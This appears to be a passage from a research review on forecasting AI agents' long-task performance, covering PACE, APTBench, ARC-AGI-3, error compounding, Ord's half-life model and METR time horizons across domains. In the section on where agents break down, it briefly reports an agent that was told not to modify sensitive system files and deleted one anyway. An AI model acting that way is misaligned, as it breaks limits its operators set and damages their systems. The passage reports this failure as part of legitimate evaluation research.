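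The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of predictive skill, because the models' scores there are close together. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard method that picks questions and weights them in one step. It ranked the 14 models perfectly when it had seen all of them, but its rank correlation for left-out models was only 0.15. Its average error was still just 2.8 points. A forecast can therefore come within three points while barely distinguishing better models from worse ones, so the rank correlation of 0.67 is more informative than the error. Without repeated sampling of the agent tasks, that correlation falls to 0.39.

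Using more questions improves PACE's predictions only a little. The average rank correlation is 0.83 with 25 questions, slightly lower with 100, and 0.87 with 400. A small number of single-turn answers apparently provides most of the predictive information PACE can extract from them.

Before PACE can replace an expensive agent benchmark, a set of models must be run on that benchmark, because PACE uses their scores to choose its cheap questions. Song and colleagues warn that its errors may grow when a new model's architecture or training differs from that of the models in this set. The chat-based forecast of simple-scaffold scores seems to have failed for this reason when developers began using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

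### Why image questions help to predict text-only work

Image questions make up 6% of the pool, but 65 of the 100 questions PACE chose to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents work entirely with text. They contribute much less to the prediction for SWE-bench Multimodal, even though its bug reports contain pictures. The table shows how many of the 100 questions test each skill, and one question can test several.

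| Agent benchmark | Image understanding | Planning | Writing code | Checking results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 20 | 39 | 3 | 51 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65 | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 25 | 27 | 22 | 35 |
| SWT-Bench | 44 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

PACE chose no coding questions for SWT-Bench, even though the benchmark's tasks consist entirely of writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already do short coding exercises, so these no longer separate good models from very good ones, while visual puzzles and questions about web pages still do.

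A question can thus be a useful predictor without testing anything the agent does. One possible reason is that several of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If they did badly on image questions for that reason, those questions partly separate them from the models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which accept images and are often better agents too. PACE also ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative when it picks questions, so better agents may tend to get some of the 65 wrong.

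The result therefore gives little reason to think that improving a model's ability to understand images would make it better at repairing software. It also doesn't cover image generation, which none of the 19 benchmarks tests.

### APTBench and the general benchmarks that failed

Qin, Xi and colleagues had found almost the opposite in *APTBench* (October 2025). They wanted to know early in training whether a model would make a good agent. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so testing it as an agent is impractical, and developers often judge it by general benchmarks instead.

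Qin and colleagues collected published results for about a dozen models. They compared the base versions' scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programs) with the finished versions' scores on four agent benchmarks. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench Verified scores differed by up to 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but repaired software about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which both scored above 92.

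The negative correlations are weak evidence that being better at mathematics or general knowledge makes models worse agents. The scores came from companies' own reports, some were missing, and all the correlations involve the same few models. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.4, a sample of 12 models would still show a negative correlation about one time in ten.

Single-turn questions can predict agent scores, so the format does not explain why these tests failed. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agents into nearly 6,000 questions that a base model can answer in a single response. A typical question shows the first several steps of a software repair and asks for the best next step. Others ask which lines contain a bug, or which statements in a research report a given web page supports. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished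 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the software questions come from another subset of the same SWE-bench collection, which may have strengthened their correlation with software repair scores. But questions about web research also correlated strongly with those scores, and shared material can't explain that. How well a test predicts agent scores seems to depend more on the content of its questions than on whether the model answers in one turn.

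*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, describes small artificial tasks that require persistence, dexterity or adaptability and fall between a single question and a full agent test. Results on a simple adaptability task, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tasks correlated above 0.8. One test takes about ten steps, but its results closely tracked those of tests that take hundreds. The paper's predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

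### Long documents and long tasks

An agent that works for hours accumulates a long history of commands, results and its own earlier decisions, so one would expect a model that handles long documents well to have an advantage. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with ten models. It compared their scores on three benchmarks of answering questions about a long text with their scores on agent tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

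They found little connection, except that MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of repeated references in a long text, was moderately correlated with the reasoning tasks. Those tasks are calculations over long documents without tools, so they hardly differ from a single-turn test.

However, this result comes from a strange calculation that ignores which model is ahead. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues measured the size of the gap on each of the two benchmarks, then correlated those sizes. If model A beats model B by 20 points at reading long documents and loses to it by 20 points as an agent, the pair still counts as evidence that the two benchmarks agree.

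An ordinary correlation of the published averages looks better for the long-document tests. It is about 0.69 when agents have only the tools for the task at hand, and about 0.46 when they have to choose from all the tools in the study. Without GPT-5, which did well at everything, the correlations fall to about 0.55 and 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on long documents but came sixth as an agent with the full set of tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on long documents and second as an agent.

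*TRAJLONG* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) removed the differences between companies by training copies of one model, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, in several ways. Some copies got an extra round of training on records of agents at work, either raw or rewritten as questions that trained the model to find a passage, combine several documents, or keep track of a file through many edits. All copies then received the same final training with examples of agents and conversations.

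The table also includes Alibaba's own finished version. GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links through a large network described in text.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | MRCR | GraphWalks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's finished version | 19.2 | 27.0 | 18.1% |
| Final training only | 16.6 | 24.1 | 42.1% |
| Raw agent records | 19.8 | 31.4 | 53.6% |
| Finding a passage | 21.6 | 29.8 | 50.9% |
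| Combining documents | 19.9 | 33.5 | 52.1% |
| Tracking edits | 19.4 | 32.8 | 53.1% |
| All three kinds of question | 20.2 | 32.3 | 54.4% |

All five copies with extra training beat the copy without it on all three tests. Among the five, higher MRCR scores went with lower software repair scores (a correlation of about −0.67), while higher GraphWalks scores went with higher repair scores (about 0.44). The copy trained to find passages had the best MRCR score and the worst repair score of the five.

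Peng and colleagues found that the results also depended on the choice of tests when they measured smaller skills before the final training. Gains on GraphWalks correlated at 0.80 with gains in choosing correct bug fixes, but MRCR and LongBench v2, a broad test of long-document understanding, showed weak or inconsistent links. Five versions are too few to establish any of these correlations. The versions are mainly useful as an experiment showing that a developer can raise one long-document score without making a better agent, even though raising a different one can also improve the agent.

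### How both sets of results can hold

A single model can change the sign of a correlation. Across five of the copies, the correlation between MRCR and software repair is −0.67. Adding the sixth, which had only the final training, changes it to about +0.77. That copy is worse at both, so its scores make the two abilities appear to rise together.

Correlations weaken when the models being compared have a narrower range of scores, even if nothing else changes. If a single-turn test and an agent test correlate at 0.8 across all models, the expected correlation falls to about 0.32 in a group whose single-turn scores vary only a quarter as much. Qin and colleagues' models mostly scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, so those tests were unlikely to predict agent scores that ranged from about 20 to over 60. Ruan and colleagues used a much more varied pool of models, which tends to strengthen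 correlations.

PACE did well within a narrow range because it could discard the questions that nearly every strong model gets right. A whole benchmark counts every question equally, so a few informative ones hardly affect the total. PACE's result therefore doesn't imply that a model's MMLU score will predict its agent score, even though MMLU was in PACE's pool of questions.

The APTBench comparison also spans the training that turns a base model into a finished one, which PACE's does not. Alibaba and Peng et al. started from the same base model, but their finished versions solved 18% and 42% of SWE-bench Verified, and up to 54% with extra training. No test of the base model could have predicted that difference, because the base model would have had only one score. PACE tests finished models, whose answers already reflect most of that training.

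Sampling error could explain much of the remaining disagreement. PACE's correlation of 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified is based on only 14 models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

### ARC-AGI before and after the puzzles became games

The ARC-AGI tests allow an unusually clean comparison because the same organization, ARC Prize Foundation, made both static and interactive versions. The static versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), show the model a few pairs of colored grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the interactive version, which turns the colored grids into games. The player isn't told the rules or even the goal, and has to work out how to win each level by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes.

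Both kinds of test avoid words and outside knowledge. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people about five minutes on average, and most of the games take them only a few minutes. The wide gap in AI scores therefore can't be due to the games taking people longer.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC-AGI-2 was almost saturated by then, but near-perfect results on its static puzzles had been almost no help in predicting scores on the games.

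The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, gives the formula. If a game has $L$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot \min\!\left(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}$$

where $h_l$ is the number of actions a first-time human player needed on level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number the agent used. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The static puzzles have no such penalty, since a model can think for as long as it likes before answering. A score below 1% thus shows that the models of March 2026 were very poor at learning a game efficiently, but not that they could win almost no levels.

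The gap closed within months. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on games that the public can't see. ARC-AGI-2 scores could not have signaled the change, because they were already close to the maximum.

The case for the older puzzles as an early signal is stronger. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low through years of larger models, then jumped in late 2024 with o1 and o3, the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Useful coding agents arrived over the following year, so the jump may well have been an early sign of them. But this happened only once, and the foundation suspects that later scores partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colors in its reasoning, although the prompt did not give the ARC color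 code.

The games have weaknesses too. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) found that blind or repetitive actions could work in all 25 public games, and that a single step could be enough in ten of them. The designers accept lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial, and checked that a million random actions would not win the later levels. Still, results on the hidden games deserve much more weight than results on the public ones.

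By December the same two teams led on both versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Fields Model won the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 puzzle competition with 91.25% and came second on the games. Tufa Labs came second on the puzzles and won on the games with 72.56%. These systems were built for the competition, so the results may only show that the two teams are good at both.

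GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on the scaffold around the model. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With a different scaffold from OpenAI, it scored 99.9% (Constantin 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this kind of scaffold preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

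A single-turn test gives the model one score, so it cannot predict a 37-point gap between that model's agent scores on two scaffolds. PACE avoided this problem by using agent scores from a single scaffold.

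## How accuracy on single steps turns into success on long tasks

Short tests can predict agent scores even if nobody knows why. The simplest explanation is that a long task contains many short steps, so a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete longer tasks. Once mistakes are rare, a small improvement in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of the tasks the model can complete.

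Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and can never repair a mistake. It completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, which falls to 50% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 gives the number of steps that the agent completes 99% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
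|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes its 50% horizon ten times longer, but someone chatting with it would hardly notice the improvement. A test of 100 questions could miss it too, because the weaker model would get a perfect score 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%.

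When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For horizons to grow tenfold a year, as METR's were by November 2026, the error rate would have to fall by about 90% a year. Starting from 90%, accuracy would then rise by 9 percentage points in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.09 in the third. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow while agents improve as fast as ever.

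The same arithmetic makes it hard to forecast from single-step accuracy. If a model makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so its horizon could be anywhere from 37 to 144 steps.

The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to fix its mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes has the same 693-step horizon as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none. A test that grades only the first answer doesn't measure this ability.

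### Adding numbers for as long as possible

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep working on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 95% accuracy on every turn would do about as well. Larger models got through more turns than smaller ones with nearly the same first-step accuracy, so a single-step test would have shown little of the difference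 between them.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers checked only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the later turns wrong. The models might have struggled with the growing length of the conversation, or with the mistakes it contained.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, small models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding wrong answers reduced accuracy in models of every size. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum may be likely.

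Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped the models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

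In another experiment, researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. If every step is equally reliable, that length implies an accuracy per step.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.942% |
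| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list is 18 times longer than Gemini's, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a few words at once without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100. Training a model to reason therefore improved both its answers to hard questions and its ability to carry out many steps, which is a good reason to expect the two to improve together.

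Adding numbers is very different from running a project. A model can add a list in groups, so handling 2,176 words may not take 2,176 steps that each depend on the last. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they found that earlier mistakes also led to later ones in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA.

### Ord's half-life

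Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured them in minutes of human work instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's 50% time horizon, and it corresponds to the half-life of a radioactive material.

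Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise in the data.

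Under this model, an agent's 99% horizon would be only about one seventieth of its 50% horizon, so an agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under two minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the November 2026 pace, the delay would be about two years.

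People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

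In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula for the success rate at length $t$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the overall time scale. When $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every task length, but $k$ hardly changed over the years.

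This formula and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but they lead to very different estimates of how long a task agents can complete with high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times longer under METR's curve. Good estimates of the 50% horizon are therefore of little use for predicting when agents will be reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### Why a falling curve can mislead

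A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining failure rate, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

For example, suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. The easy tasks keep the four-hour average above the 26% that a single constant failure rate would predict from the one-hour result. Someone who assumed a single rate might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had become more reliable as it worked.

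*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however accurately METR measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task can provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, two successful one-hour runs are as likely as one successful two-hour run on a task of the same difficulty per minute. If the rate rises during a task, the successful two-hour run is less likely than the two successful one-hour runs, because the failure rate is higher in its second hour than in its first.

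Zhao applied this idea to METR's public records. The main analyses gave no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In METR's older data, comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, three of the five strong models with enough suitable runs showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs on only the tasks that people had timed.

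These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. One is that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones. A rising rate could mean that errors build up, as they did in the running sums, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao notes that telling these explanations apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

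### Comparing the parts with the whole

In July 2026, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, proposed a way to check whether a long task is harder than its parts. Researchers first divide the task into stages with clear tests of success. They start the same agent at each stage, with all the earlier work already done correctly, and measure its success rate $q_i$. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task, which the researchers compare with the rate they observe when the agent does everything itself:

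$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

Peng and colleagues call $\Gamma$ the horizon residual. In their invented example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Multiplying the four success rates gives an expected 41% chance of completing them all, so failing more than half the time would not by itself show that the agent has special difficulty with long tasks. But if the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, and its success rate is about a quarter of what its results on single repairs predict.

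A residual near zero means that ordinary compounding explains the result. A negative residual means that the agent did better than expected, perhaps because it fixed earlier mistakes.

Measuring the residual takes many attempts. With 50 at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the 95% interval for that fourfold shortfall would be about 1.7 to 10, even if all the attempts were independent.

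The residual also doesn't identify a cause. Starting an agent at the third stage removes its earlier mistakes, but it may also show the agent how to divide up the work, and separate attempts may get more total time. Peng and colleagues found no earlier study that had carried out their full procedure.

### ChainSWE and bugs that depend on earlier fixes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes affect overlapping code. Seven models worked on the bugs in order, each with three ways of managing its conversation. In the clean condition, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier fixes with the developers' correct ones before each new bug. In the other conditions, the agent had to build on its own changes.

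| What the agent starts from | Bugs fixed | Chains with every bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Its own earlier changes, in a new conversation | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Its own earlier changes, in the same conversation | 36.9% | 16.7% |

Later bugs were not harder in themselves. On average across the models, agents fixed 65% of the third bugs when they started from correct code, but only 22% when they inherited their own earlier changes. On the first bug, where there was nothing to inherit, the results were almost the same in both conditions.

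Most of the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% may be due to compounding, so it isn't strong evidence that agents do worse on long tasks than compounding predicts. The formula treats one mistake as fatal, so an agent that fails to fix the first bug should also fail to fix the others. Testing for harm beyond compounding requires comparing complete chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each fix started from correct code, and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. The residual is only 0.16, compared with 1.41 in the invented example.

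The success rates for the third bug fit this explanation. Agents fixed it in 22% of chains and fixed all three bugs in 17%, so roughly three quarters of the third-bug fixes came after two earlier successes. Agents that got the first fixes right could often continue. But chains of three are very short, and 100 chains are too few to measure such a small residual precisely.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on later bugs in the simplest setup. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when starting from correct code. Some of these failures would have happened by chance, since a model can fix a bug in one attempt and fail in the next. But the researchers traced many to incomplete earlier work. In one project, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later fix then failed because it depended on changes to the other three.

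### Why SWE-Milestone's 80% and 38% don't fit the formula

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer projects. From the histories of seven open-source programs, the researchers reconstructed 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together add or improve part of the software. When agents started each milestone from the developers' code, they scored above about 80%. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

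The 80% and 38% are partial-credit scores, not probabilities of completing anything. Deng and colleagues combined the share of required new tests that the agent made pass with a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass, so an agent can score 80% on every milestone without completing one. The 38% is also an average over milestones, not the chance of finishing the whole program. Programs have an average of 14 milestones, and raising 80% to the 14th power gives about 4%, but comparing the 38% with that figure would misleadingly suggest that the agent did far better than expected.

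Agents did much worse when they had to build on their own earlier work, which caused the fall from 80% to 38%. We can't tell from those two figures how much of the fall was ordinary compounding, since one early mistake can break tests for many later milestones. To calculate the part that compounding doesn't explain, researchers would need the chance of fully completing each milestone from a clean start, and would then multiply those chances along the path of milestones that depend on one another. The benchmark records full completions, and in the continuous setting no agent completed more than 13.4% of the milestones.

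The ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone results are hard to compare for the same reason. ChainSWE's 36.5% is the share of bugs fully fixed, while SWE-Milestone's 38% includes a lot of unfinished work.

### Recovering from mistakes

In SWE-Milestone, agents kept adding required features at a fairly steady rate throughout each project, but they also broke more and more existing features without repairing them. A single-turn coding test would measure their ability to write new code but miss their failure to keep existing features working.

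Specializing in code didn't guarantee success either. GPT-5.2 scored 23%, while GPT-5.2-Codex, a version tuned for programming, scored 13%. The Codex version rarely ran tests, so it was less likely to notice what it had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them excessively and didn't do especially well. Agents that tested moderately tended to score best, and those that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests tended to score worst. These are correlations, so it isn't clear that making an agent test more would raise its score.

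Sinha and colleagues could protect a model from its earlier mistakes by deleting them from the conversation. That is much less useful in software, where the mistakes remain in the code. In one ChainSWE condition, agents started a new conversation for each bug and still did badly on later bugs. To recover, an agent has to find and fix the mistake, which takes extra steps and may introduce new mistakes.

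### Remembering what matters

An agent could also fail because it forgets what it has done or what someone asked for. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can process at once and from a system's ability to keep information for later. By keeping good notes, an agent can complete a long task even if it can only process a little text at a time. Models that can process very long texts may still start every session with no memory of the last.

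Keeping more of the conversation barely helped most of the agents in ChainSWE. GPT-5.5 was the exception, fixing 46.8% of bugs when it kept the conversation from earlier bugs, up from 42.2%. Replacing old messages with summaries seemed to hurt. Building on their own changes reduced agents' success by 33% when they kept each bug's full conversation in context, and by 40% when they summarized it.

Peng and colleagues report that on SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of 20 project-sized tasks, none of the 71 attempts in which an agent compressed its conversation succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. But compression may not have caused the failures, because agents compress their conversations when they run out of space, and an agent that is already stuck is more likely to run out. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the compression.

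### Planning, and where agents break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared agents' failures across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 records of agents at work.

Success rates often stayed fairly steady as tasks first grew longer, then dropped sharply. If each step had the same chance of success, the largest drop in percentage points would come at the start. The pattern therefore suggests that steps become less reliable in longer tasks, although the added steps may also have been harder. The sharp drop came after small increases in length for agents on websites, and later for agents working with databases and operating systems.

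Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories and found that planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial share. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files but deleted one much later. The instruction was still in its context, so a larger context would not have helped. Planning errors were especially damaging because they tended to come early, and the agent then correctly carried out many steps of a bad plan.

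A language model assigned most of these labels. On a sample of 40 failures, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was only 0.61, so the boundaries between planning, memory and other errors are not very clear. The main tests also used GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were well behind the best agents by late 2026. Newer models can probably handle much longer tasks before they break down, and they may fail for different reasons.

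Better planning or memory can come from the scaffold as well as the model. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much each contributes to an agent's ability to complete long tasks.

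## Growth rates compared across domains, and the case of computer use

Nearly all the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons involve software. If horizons in other kinds of work grow at the same pace, forecasters could apply the software trend to abilities that nobody has measured for long. To test whether they do, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to driving.

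### Inferring a horizon from a published score

METR ran almost no new experiments. It picked benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people take on the tasks and for which many leading models had public scores. It then estimated time horizons from those scores, using the same S-shaped curve as for its own tasks.

When scores were available for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR could estimate both a model's horizon and the slope of its curve. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks, about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A program then tried different horizons until the predicted average score matched the published one.

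For example, suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes and a model scores 80%. The assumed slope implies a horizon of about 50 minutes, five times as long as any task the model attempted. If the true slope were twice as steep, the horizon would be 22 minutes. The estimates are therefore least reliable for models that do very well or very badly.

METR also adjusted for human failures on some benchmarks by dividing the average human time by the success rate, so a 10-minute task that half of people can do counts as 20 minutes. For multiple-choice tests, it accounted for lucky guesses.

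METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it had already measured the models' horizons. The shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of the original horizons and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 exaggerated the newest models' horizons and made growth look too fast.

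Some of the human times are also little more than educated guesses. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he estimated about 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

### Similar rates, very different levels

Science questions, mathematics contests and code all had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group, so their fast growth was not peculiar to METR's benchmark.

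Agents that operated a computer through its screen or used websites had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but those horizons were growing at a similar rate. In every domain METR examined, growth was consistent with an exponential or slightly faster trend.

But two to six months is a wide range for a forecaster. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows only fourfold. Someone who used the wrong rate from this group could be off by a factor of 16 after a year.

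Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR estimated this from an enthusiasts' website that records how far the cars travel between takeovers by the human driver. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. With a constant failure rate, as in Ord's half-life model, an average of 100 minutes between takeovers gives a 50% horizon of $100 \ln 2$, or about 69 minutes.

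Owners may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. METR also thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but could not get suitable data on it. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's system, and the best driving systems may have improved at a different rate.

Tesla's slower rate still suggests that the other domains improve at similar rates because of something they share. The same general-purpose language models produced most of the scores in science, mathematics and code, so improving those models could raise scores in all three. Tesla's system is a separate model trained on driving data.

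### Why video questions have no time horizon

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video questions failed this test. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that gentle decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, but this would not show that the model could do 17 hours of work.

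Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material, which might hide a real effect of length. METR therefore tested GPT-4o mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the video segments needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

METR suspects that a question about an hour of video takes roughly as many steps to answer as one about a minute of video. The model has to find a few relevant moments in either case. A long software task, by contrast, has more steps that can go wrong than a short one. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they would take to answer.

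A model's ability to process an hour of video is therefore little evidence of whether it can work for an hour. A job's price is a similarly poor measure of its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

### From a gap to a delay

If two horizons double at the same rate $D$, the ratio between them stays constant. The time the lower one needs to reach the other's present level is

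$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{high}}}{h_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap takes about 5.6 doublings, or nearly 23 months, to close, which is why METR described computer use as about two years behind. The lag would be only 11 months if horizons doubled every two months, and almost three years if they doubled every six months.

When two domains grow at different rates, the delay between them changes over time. A horizon that doubles every four months gains three doublings in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months gains 0.6 of a doubling. The ratio between the two horizons grows about fivefold every year, so a gap between software and Tesla's driving would keep widening.

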